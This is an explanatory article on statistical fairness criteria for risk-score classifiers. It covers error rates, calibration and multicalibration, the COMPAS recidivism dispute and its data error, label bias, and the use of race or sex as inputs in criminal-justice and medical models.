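# Fairness criteria for classifiers with calibrated probabilities: accuracy, single thresholds and equal error rates

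## Scores, decisions and error rates: the terms, a worked example and the COMPAS dispute

A classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into two classes, for example loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Banks, hospitals and courts use classifiers built from records of past cases. In most of these, a statistical model gives each person a score that estimates the probability of some outcome, and a cutoff turns the score into a yes or a no. Researchers who study fairness in classification ask whether these decisions fairly treat groups such as racial groups or men and women. They have developed statistical criteria, like equal error rates in both groups, that anyone with the data can check.

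Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, trace statistical risk assessment in criminal justice back to parole decisions in the 1920s. American researchers debated what makes a test fair throughout the decade after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but that debate had mostly ended by 1980. The current debate began in 2016, when a newsroom and a software company drew opposite conclusions from the same Florida court records.

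Fairness criteria can conflict even when the scores are as good as possible. Suppose a decision-maker knows each person's true probability, meaning the share of people with exactly the same recorded features for whom the outcome happens. They make the fewest mistakes by acting on everyone above a single cutoff, which holds every person to the same standard regardless of group. But this rule usually selects a larger share of one group than of another and has different error rates for the two. The dispute is over whether those differences are an injustice or just what a fair rule produces when groups differ.

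### The terms

The *outcome*, Y, is what the score predicts. It equals 1 if the event happens (a new arrest within two years, say) and 0 if it does not. The *group*, A, is the category across which one judges fairness. The *score*, S, is a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that Y is 1. The *decision*, D, is the yes-or-no action based on the score. A person with D = 1 is "flagged", whether the flag brings a burden such as detention or a benefit such as a loan. The *base rate*, or prevalence, of a group is the share of its members for whom Y is 1.

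Decisions and outcomes take two values each, so everyone in a group falls into one of four cells.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged (D = 0) | true negative (TN) | false negative (FN) |
| Flagged (D = 1) | false positive (FP) | true positive (TP) |

All the rates in the debate come from dividing some of these cells by others:

- Selection rate: the share of the whole group that the rule flags, (TP + FP) / everyone.
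- False positive rate (FPR): the share flagged among those for whom Y is 0, FP / (FP + TN).
- False negative rate (FNR): the share not flagged among those for whom Y is 1, FN / (FN + TP). One minus the FNR is the true positive rate.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged people for whom Y is 1, TP / (TP + FP).
- False omission rate (FOR): the share of unflagged people for whom Y is 1, FN / (FN + TN).
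- Accuracy: the share of the whole group that the rule gets right, (TP + TN) / everyone.

The denominators of these rates matter. FPR and FNR group people by what they turned out to do and measure how often the rule got them wrong. PPV and FOR group people by the decision they received and measure how often the outcome followed. The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in print during the 2016 dispute.

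### Two groups and one cutoff

Suppose there are two groups, group A and group B, of 1,000 people each. (In formulas, the letter A by itself is the group variable, not group A.) Everyone has a score of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the scores are calibrated by group, meaning that in each group, a share s of the people with score s have Y equal to 1. In both groups, then, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome. The groups differ only in how many people have each score.

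| Score | Group A: people | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Group B: people | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The base rate is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. A single cutoff of 0.5 for everybody flags only the people with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. Adding up the rows gives the four cells needed to calculate the rates.

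| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 200 | 100 |
| False negatives | 100 | 200 |
| True negatives | 200 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Selection rate | 70% | 30% |
| FPR | 50% | 16.7% |
| FNR | 16.7% | 50% |
| PPV | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| FOR | 33.3% | 28.6% |

The rule classifies 700 people in each group correctly, but it flags half of the people with Y = 0 in group A and only one sixth of those in group B. It misses one sixth of the people with Y = 1 in group A and half of those in group B.

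The rule does not use group membership, and a score of 0.6 carries the same risk in both groups. The FPR differs because people with Y = 0 tend to have higher scores in group A. One in five people with a score of 0.8 will not have the outcome. Group A has 400 people at 0.8, so 80 of them are flagged despite having Y = 0, compared with 20 of the 100 people at 0.8 in group B. Among everyone with Y = 0, the average score is 0.5 in group A and 0.33 in group B, and a cutoff at 0.5 flags a larger share of them in group A. The FNR differs because people with Y = 1 also tend to have higher scores in group A, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.5 in group B, so a larger share of them fall below the cutoff in group B.

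The smaller gaps in PPV and FOR also come from mixing different scores. Group A's flagged people consist of 300 with a score of 0.6 and 400 with a score of 0.8, for an average of 71.4%. Group B's flagged people mostly score 0.6, and their average is 66.7%. Below the cutoff, most people in group A score 0.4 and most in group B score 0.2. So even perfectly calibrated scores do not make PPV exactly equal once a cutoff combines several scores.

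### The COMPAS dispute

Real data from Broward County, Florida, show almost the same pattern. In *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation published in May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues accused COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool widely used in courts, of bias against black defendants. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, uses more than a hundred facts about a defendant, not including race, to produce a risk score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

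The article opened with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old black woman with some juvenile misdemeanours had scored 8, and two years later she had no new charges. A 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions had scored 3 and went on to commit a major burglary. The first score was a false positive and the second a false negative. A score that is right about two times in three will produce such pairs in any combination of races, so the article's case depends on the counts of these errors rather than on the two examples.

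ProPublica's companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the method and the error rates. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept the people scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence, other than traffic tickets and similar offences, led to a jail booking within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a flag. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants were flagged, an FPR of 44.8%, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23.5%. The FNR was lower for black defendants, at 28.0%, than for white defendants, at 47.7%.

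Northpointe, which has since become Equivant, replied with a report. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company argued that the score satisfied *predictive parity*, which means equal PPV across groups. Of the flagged defendants, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge learns much the same thing from a flag in either group. Northpointe argued that an unbiased score should be expected to produce unequal error rates when two groups have different distributions of scores. In a passage that ProPublica quoted, the company also dismissed the error rates as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency."

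A second defence came from criminologists with no stake in the product. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp applied the accepted standard for bias in educational and psychological tests to ProPublica's files. Under this standard, a given score should go with the same outcome rate in each group. This is the same idea as calibration in the example above, but looser, because COMPAS scores are ranks and not probabilities. In a regression that predicted rearrest from age, sex, race and COMPAS score, race added nothing statistically significant once the score was included, and the slope between score and rearrest did not differ by race. By category, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants with a low score reoffended, 53% and 56% with a medium score, and 73% and 75% with a high one. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016)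 reported in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, a newspaper article that October, that 61% of black defendants and 60% of white defendants who scored seven reoffended.

COMPAS scores were not calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a "high" label overstated women's risk relative to men's. There was no such gap by race.

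Several other objections were about method. Northpointe objected that merging "medium" with "high" inflated the FPR, and Flores and colleagues called the merger a false dichotomy and reran the numbers with only "high" as a flag. In their sample, this lowers the FPR from 42% to 14% for black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. That gives their objection little support, because the gap shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs. She also noted that a cutoff as high as seven fits badly with evidence that a false negative is more serious than a false positive here, with estimates ranging from 2.6 times to more than 15 times as serious.

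Flores and colleagues made a stronger case against the regressions. ProPublica had reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record. This cannot show that COMPAS overstated black defendants' risk, since the regression controlled for only a few facts and COMPAS uses over a hundred. The regression also used rearrest to predict a score given before the rearrest. Elsewhere, ProPublica had inferred that the score worked differently by race from an interaction term with a p-value of 0.0578, even though the sample had more than 10,000 people and even trivial differences tend to be statistically significant in a sample that large.

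ProPublica stood by its findings. Its replies contain the best statement of its case, but also two common mistakes. The general reply says that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the FPRs, which are percentages of the defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the rate that the reply describes was slightly higher for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* then cites the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the FPR, which is 1.61 for black and 2.23 for white defendants. It infers that a white defendant with a higher-risk score is more likely to reoffend than a black one, but ProPublica's own table gives 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants. The likelihood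 ratio is the factor by which a higher-risk score multiplies the odds of reoffending, and black defendants started from higher odds.

Another argument was that COMPAS put "too many" black defendants in the higher-risk category, because it flagged 59% of them when 51% reoffended. It flagged 35% of white defendants, when 39% reoffended. A cutoff in the middle of the scale tends to produce such mismatches between the selection rate and the base rate, so they do not by themselves show an error in the scores. The calibrated scores in the worked example produce the same pattern, flagging 70% of a group with a base rate of 60% and 30% of a group with a base rate of 40%.

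The stronger part of the reply is that judges and defendants have different questions. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased for the person passing sentence, but that "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased." A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is the PPV. The FPR matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it is the chance of being flagged anyway. In Broward County the FPR was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and recalculations by Northpointe and its defenders did not remove the gap.

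While the dispute was still unsettled, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing without violating due process, provided that the report given to the judge carries certain cautions. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes these cautions, including that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk, and that nobody had yet validated the score on a Wisconsin population.

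### What was wrong with the data

Both sides and a growing academic literature used the same ProPublica files for three years without noticing a mistake in the two-year file. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so the file should have excluded everyone screened after 1 April 2014, because they could not have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica instead kept anyone who had two years of records *or* had reoffended within two years. As a result, someone screened in September 2014 was in the file only if they had reoffended.

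The file of 7,214 people therefore included 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the other rates depends on their denominators.

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,139 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
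| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 48.8% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% | 27% | 22% |

The error does not affect the FPR, which counts only people who did not reoffend, because it added no such people. It barely changes the FNR, because the surplus reoffenders had nearly the same mix of scores as the rest (62% of them medium or high, against 63%). ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work that still uses the episode as its example, quotes these error rates, which were the sound figures in the dispute.

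The correction changes Northpointe's evidence more. In the corrected data, slightly more than half of flagged white defendants did not reoffend, and the racial gap in PPV widens from about four points to about six. That can still be called approximate parity, and a gap of this sort is to be expected when different scores above a cutoff are grouped together. Barenstein also found that the uncorrected reoffending rate was too high at all ten scores, so the 60% and 61% at score seven, which come from the same files, are presumably both too high. The difference in base rates between the groups, which Northpointe's explanation relied on, is as large as before.

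Other weaknesses are harder to correct. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and court records and found 3.75% of them wrong. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation and parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scales for those defendants, so the objection seems to apply more to the county than to ProPublica. The data also come from only one county, and *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), which reanalysed the files by time to rearrest, warns that results may differ in places with other criminal justice practices.

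The most serious problem is that Y in these data measures new arrests rather than new crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out in their newspaper article that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods, or biased arrest decisions, could lead to more arrests among black people for the same conduct. Some of the gap between 43% and 30% might then be due to policing. Choosing between FPR, PPV and calibration doesn't fix this, because all three are calculated as if the recorded outcome were the true one.

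Still, both sides accepted the recorded outcomes for the purpose of the argument, and each had measured a real property of the scores. ProPublica wanted equal false positive and false negative rates for black and white defendants, while its critics wanted a given flag or score to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Neither side had shown that a better instrument or better cutoffs could not meet both criteria, and within months several groups of researchers were asking whether any score could.

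## What calibration means and what it leaves open

Defenders of COMPAS argued that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants. Researchers call this calibration, but they use the word for more than one condition. A score can meet even the strictest of these conditions without using most of what a decision-maker knows about a person.

### Calibration overall, calibration by group and sufficiency

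| Condition | What must hold at every score s |
|---|---|
| Calibration overall | Of all people with score s, a share s have Y = 1 |
| Calibration by group | In each group, of the people with score s, a share s have Y = 1 |
| Sufficiency | The share of people with score s who have Y = 1 is the same in each group, whatever that share is |

Calibration by group implies both overall calibration and sufficiency, and those two together imply calibration by group, but neither is enough alone. Suppose a model gives all 2,000 people in the worked example a score of 0.5. Half of them have the outcome, so the score is calibrated overall. But the outcome rate is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so the score is too low for group A and too high for group B. Now suppose someone relabels the original scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The groups still have the same outcome rate at each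 score, which satisfies sufficiency, but the scores are no longer probabilities. COMPAS scores are ranks of this kind, so its defenders could show at most sufficiency.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a review of the main fairness criteria, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) use "calibration" to mean sufficiency. They point out that a score of one minus the true probability would meet this definition. In the worked example, people in both groups with a true probability of 0.8 would score 0.2. The two groups' outcome rates at that score would still match, but a decision-maker who trusted the score would flag the people with the lowest true probabilities.

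Calibration by group rules that out, but it still allows a score that is nearly useless. For example, a score could give everyone in group A that group's base rate, 0.6, and everyone in group B theirs, 0.4. Both numbers are correct as averages, so the score is calibrated by group. With a cutoff of 0.5, it flags all of group A and nobody in group B, so the FPR becomes 100% in A and 0% in B, and accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) calls this score "pathological".

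They also prove, more generally, that scores are always calibrated by group if we sort people by group and any selection of their features, then give everyone in a cell that cell's outcome rate. Calibrated scores can therefore range widely, from one number per group to the true probability, and we cannot tell them apart with a calibration test.

### Calibration as a by-product of training

Liu and colleagues show that ordinary training often produces calibration, which much of the COMPAS debate treated as something a developer has to build in. Training picks the model with the lowest average *loss* from some family of models. Loss is a penalty for the distance between score and outcome. With squared error, the loss for one person is (S − Y)². If a model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5 but 60% of them have the outcome, raising the score to 0.6 lowers the average loss. Training will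 make that change if the model is flexible enough and its inputs identify who is in group A.

Their theorem uses two quantities. The *excess risk* is the difference between the model's average loss, L(f), and L\*, the average loss of the true probability given both the features and group membership. The *calibration gap* is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among people with the same score and group. The theorem states that

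calibration gap ≤ 4 √((L(f) − L\*) / κ),

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss and equals 1 for squared error. The same bound holds for the corresponding gap in sufficiency.

For squared error, a short argument bounds the calibration gap with a better constant. If f is the score and p is the true probability, the excess risk is the average of (f − p)². Among people who share a score and a group, the outcome rate is the average of p, so the calibration error is the absolute value of the average of f − p, which is at most the average of |f − p|. Across the whole population, the average of |f − p| is at most the square root of the average of (f − p)², so the calibration gap is at most the square root of the excess risk.

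In the worked example, the average squared loss is 0.20 for the true probabilities and 0.25 for the flat score of 0.5. The excess risk is therefore 0.05, and its square root, 0.22, is well above the actual calibration gap of 0.10. A small calibration gap does not guarantee a small excess risk, since the base-rate score has a gap of zero and an excess risk of 0.04. The bound is much weaker for small groups. For a single group, the constant 4 in the bound becomes 2 divided by the square root of the group's share of the population, which is 20 for a group that makes up 1%.

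Liu and colleagues split the excess risk under squared error into three parts. The first comes from having too little training data, and the second from using a family of models too simple to fit the real pattern. The third is whatever group membership adds to the prediction beyond the other features. This part is zero if the features reveal the group, or if the group makes no difference among people with the same features. Otherwise, more data cannot remove it.

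To test the theory, they trained logistic regressions, a standard model for probabilities, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using a dataset with 14 features for 48,842 people. They then compared outcome rates by sex and by race within each tenth of the scores. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped in every tenth, even when the model did not use the group variable. This test is lenient because small groups have wide intervals. More training data narrowed the sufficiency gap further, but not the gap between groups in the average scores of people with the same outcome.

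Models in use can be far from calibrated. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports that a model used in a large healthcare system overstated malnutrition risk for both black and white patients, and slightly more for white patients. A standard recalibration removed most of the error for both groups, although they still differed on some measures.

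Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a suitable fairness criterion only where we would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair given enough data. If training produces calibrated probabilities by default, a developer who reports calibration has shown little more than that the model was trained competently.

### Multicalibration

One response is to require calibration for many more groups. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be calibrated on every set of people in a large collection. The sets can overlap and need not be defined by race or sex. A natural choice is every set that a simple computation can pick out from the recorded features, such as the sets defined by combinations of four attributes. Calibration on every conceivable set would require knowing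 each person's true probability, which no limited sample can supply.

The definition allows a tolerance, α. A score is α-calibrated on a set if, leaving aside at most a share α of its members, the people with prediction v have an average true probability within α of v. The algorithm reaches this by repeated correction:

1. Give everyone a prediction of 0.5, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bins.
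2. Take one set and one bin, and find the people in the set whose current predictions fall in the bin. Skip them if there are too few.
3. Compare their average prediction with their average outcome in the data.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all of these predictions by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Continue through all sets and bins until a full pass requires no shift. Then replace each prediction with the average of its bin.

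The process has to stop because every shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. With N people, the total squared distance between the two is at most N at the start. If the bins have width λ and the smallest set contains a share γ of the population, each shift reduces that distance by at least α³λγN/16, so there can be at most 16/(α³λγ) shifts, however many sets the collection contains.

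In the worked example, suppose the collection contains only group A and group B. With enough data and narrow bins, the algorithm moves group A to 0.6 and group B to 0.4, then stops at the useless base-rate score. Now add a third set, people with a prior arrest, and suppose it consists of the 1,000 people whose true probability is 0.6 or 0.8. The 700 of them in group A have an outcome rate of 71.4%, so the algorithm raises their predictions from 0.6 to 0.714. It raises the predictions for the 300 in group B from 0.4 to 0.667. The remaining 300 people in group A still have a prediction of 0.6, though only a third have the outcome, and the remaining 700 in group B have a prediction of 0.4 and an outcome rate of 28.6%. The next pass lowers both predictions. Adding this one set makes the score separate high-risk from low-risk people within each group and reduces the average squared loss from 0.24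 to 0.21, close to the minimum of 0.20.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a limit on the accuracy lost through multicalibration. Starting from any model, one can find a multicalibrated score whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is larger by less than 6α. This limit is loose, since with α at 0.01 it permits an increase of 0.06, more than the whole difference between the flat score of 0.5 and the true probabilities in the worked example. They also show that if the corrections change a model's predictions a lot, the predictions improve.

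The main constraints are data and computation. Earlier shifts determine which people the algorithm checks next, so repeated use of one sample risks fitting its noise. A technique from differential privacy controls this risk by limiting the influence of any single record. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, but it also grows as 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5). For a tolerance α of 0.1 and sets of at least a tenth of the population (γ = 0.1), that factor is ten million before any constants. Running time is proportional to the number of sets, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can avoid this kind of search for every collection of sets.

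*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that when predictions are made one at a time for T people, T^(2/3) is essentially the best possible growth rate for total error. The best algorithms already achieved this rate, but the only known lower bound was about T^0.544, from a 2025 result on ordinary calibration. At the T^(2/3) rate, the average error per person falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of T, so halving it takes eight times as many people. For learning from a fixed dataset, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) analyses how much data is needed when an ordinary training routine searches through the sets.

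*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends multicalibration from averages to spread and skewness, for example in predictions of how long patients stay in hospital. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) studies when the corrections converge and when they carry over to a new population without retraining. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures and corrects miscalibration on real data using only weak labels, which are indirect or incomplete records of the outcome. This requires an assumption about how the weak labels relate to the true outcome, and that relation is disputed for some labels, such as arrest records.

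### Discrimination by withheld information

Although the base-rate score doesn't help anyone make accurate decisions, a decision-maker could find it very useful for favouring one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants, including dangerous ones, and detain some black defendants. To avoid accusations of bias, the official applies the same 30% cutoff to everybody. In each racial group, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests and other information to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%.

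Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and that the same information would have sorted white defendants in the same way. An average of 20% requires twice as many people at 10% as at 40%, for example these numbers:

| True probability | People in each group | Score if black | Score if white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 400 | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 200 | 40% | 20% |

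The scores are calibrated by group. Black and white defendants with a score of 20% both reoffend 20% of the time, and every white defendant has that score. The official applies the same cutoff to everyone's score but not to their true probability of reoffending, and so detains 200 black defendants while releasing 200 white defendants who are exactly as dangerous.

A subtler method is to add random noise to the favoured group's data and then fit an ordinary model. The noise makes the data less predictive, so the model moves each member's score towards the group average, but the scores are still calibrated. Someone who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the data were poor to begin with or the official added noise to them.

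*Redlining* worked on the same principle. Lenders judged applicants by neighbourhood alone, so they refused loans to well-qualified minority applicants who lived in poorer areas. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's version, black and white applicants from the same zip code default at equal rates, but black applicants tend to live in zip codes with more defaults. A score that uses only the zip code is calibrated for both races, and a bank can cite it to justify turning down nearly all black applicants. The bank loses money because it refuses creditworthy customers.

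The redlining bank withholds information about the group it wants to harm, whereas the official does this to the group he wants to help. Which choice works depends on whether the group's average is above or below the cutoff, since discarding information moves everyone's score towards that average. If Y = 1 meant repaying a loan in the worked example, a lender could give everyone in group B a score of 0.4 and reject them all. Those rejected would include 300 people with true probabilities of 0.6 or 0.8, of whom 200 would have repaid.

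Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had done this on purpose, but carelessness can have the same effect. Using ProPublica's data, they built a standard statistical model to predict violent reoffending. Given a randomly chosen reoffender and non-reoffender, their model ranked the reoffender higher 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS, so COMPAS had left some available information unused. A developer can also neglect a group because it is small or unprofitable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender whose algorithm concentrates on the communities with the most profitable borrowers and gives everyone in a poorer community the same low score.

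The official's score in this example would fail a test for multicalibration, because far more than 20% of white defendants with many prior arrests would reoffend. But the test requires access to the defendants' features, and it cannot detect when a score ignores information that nobody collected.

Coarse labels such as "low" and "high" create another opportunity. A single cutoff usually leaves the outcome rates at each label slightly different between groups, as in the worked example, but Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a developer can make them equal by using different cutoffs for each group. The labels then pass a calibration test, although some people in one group are "high" while equally risky people in the other are not. (Coarsening can also serve to equalise error rates, which comes up later with the combinations of criteria that remain possible.)

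### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

So far we have assumed that the outcome recorded in the data is the one that matters. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness in production systems, observes that calibration and most other criteria rely on this assumption. Researchers often acknowledge that the recorded outcomes might be biased, but they rarely measure the bias.

Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and that police arrest 75% of the offenders in one group but only 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate, and checking the score against arrest records won't reveal the error. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this *label bias* and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle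 to fair prediction. They advise predicting an outcome that is less affected by it. They cite evidence that minority drug offenders are much more likely to be arrested than white ones, whereas the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes matches what victims report.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for how much care they needed. It was well calibrated for cost, since black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile,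 the score that triggered automatic enrolment, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This example is stronger than the arrest example because the researchers had both cost and health data for the same patients, so they could see that the score was calibrated to cost but not to health. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company that made the algorithm on a simple remedy, predicting a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's regulators also demanded that the company investigate the algorithm. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) reports that federal rules since May 2025 have required health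 systems and clinicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even an accurate record may cover only some people. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. The missing outcomes do not harm calibration if judges based their decisions only on features that the model also has, and released some people with every combination of those features. Calibration can suffer when judges act on things that the file does not record, such as a defendant's behaviour in court.

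Suppose 100 people in each of two groups share the same recorded features, and 60 in each group would reoffend if released. In the first group, judges release everybody, so the recorded reoffending rate is 60%. In the second, judges use what they see in court to release only the 50 people who look safest, of whom 20 reoffend, so the recorded rate is 40%. A model trained on these records will give the groups scores of 0.6 and 0.4. It will pass a calibration test on the people who were released, but it will understate the risk of the second group as a whole.

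Corbett-Davies and Goel describe some partial solutions. ProPublica counted reoffending over a defendant's first two years out of custody, so its data include many people whom judges initially detained. This is reasonable, but time in jail may itself change what a person does afterwards. Researchers can also use the randomness in human decisions. If similar defendants come before strict and lenient judges by chance, researchers can use the behavior of those released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges might have behaved.

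### Features that predict differently in different groups

A feature can also have a different meaning in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a black and a white defendant who have made the same number of drug sales and pose the same risk. The black defendant probably has more drug arrests, because police arrest black drug offenders more often. A model that treats an arrest as the same evidence for everyone will rate him as riskier than the white defendant. The model can still be calibrated overall, because its overestimates for black defendants and its underestimates for white defendants cancel out.

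Unlike label bias, this problem can be solved statistically, as long as the outcome is accurate. The developer can add group membership to the model or fit a separate model for each group, and the model will then give less weight to drug arrests for black defendants. Some developers instead remove any feature that predicts differently by group. This keeps group membership out of the model but discards information, which carries the same risk as in redlining.

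### Group membership as an input

The clearest case for including group membership is sex in recidivism scores. Broward County's COMPAS scores ignored sex, and so overstated women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and that the gap was about two points across the whole scale. Their data contain the two-year error, but that error is unlikely to explain a gap this large and regular. A court that detained everyone above a fixed score would hold some women while releasing more dangerous men.

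Wisconsin scores men and women on separate scales. In *Loomis*, the defendant argued that this violated due process, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed because using sex made the scores more accurate. The court did not decide whether separate scales violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Using race in medicine is more controversial. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

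People who favor keeping race as an input cite calibration. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* compares two versions of a model that helps decide how often women are screened. With race and ethnicity, the model was well calibrated in all groups. Without them, it overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. It also gave an elevated risk rating to a smaller share of the black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, and who might have benefited from more frequent screening. Compared with that version, however, the one with race and ethnicity identified a smaller share of the Asian and white women who developed advanced cancer.

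Predicting heart disease raises the same issue. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations leave out race, because including it might suggest that racial differences in risk are biological, and offer an optional index of deprivation by zip code instead. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* objects that an area's average is a poor guide to an individual, which is also the statistical objection to redlining. Over three years, 35.9% of black patients in its data had a cardiovascular event, compared with 20.7% of white patients. Leaving race out of the model would understate a typical black patient's risk by about three percentage points. This is much smaller than the 15-point difference between the groups because the other features already provide most of the information that race would add.

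The case against using race is that it can build a past error or injustice into a patient's treatment. Until 2021, the standard formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test raised the result for black patients, by 16% to 21% according to Oza (2026) in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*. A higher result means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could hide severe disease and delay a transplant. Hospitals phased out the formula, and the national transplant network made transplant programmes submit corrections for black patients already on the waiting list. More black patients then gained access to transplants. This is strong evidence that the formula affected treatment, but it does not by itself show which formula is more accurate. Khazanchi and colleagues make a similar case against using race to judge how badly a worker's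 lungs are impaired, an assessment that can affect compensation.

Calibration alone cannot settle whether a model is fair, because two well-calibrated models can make different errors for the same group. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* tests the effect of adding race to a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. Overall accuracy stayed at 76.75%, and both versions were generally well calibrated. But with race added, the share of admitted patients that the model correctly identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% among black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% among Hispanic patients. False alarms also became rarer in both groups, and accuracy within each group rose slightly.

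If doctors admitted the right patients, the model with race had learned that black and Hispanic patients needed admission less often than their other features suggested. If doctors were too slow to admit them, the model had learned to repeat that mistake. Adding race corrects for features that predict differently by group, but if the recorded outcome is biased, it also makes the model better at reproducing that bias. The dispute over a particular tool therefore depends heavily on whether the recorded outcome is trustworthy, and comparing scores with that outcome cannot show whether it is.

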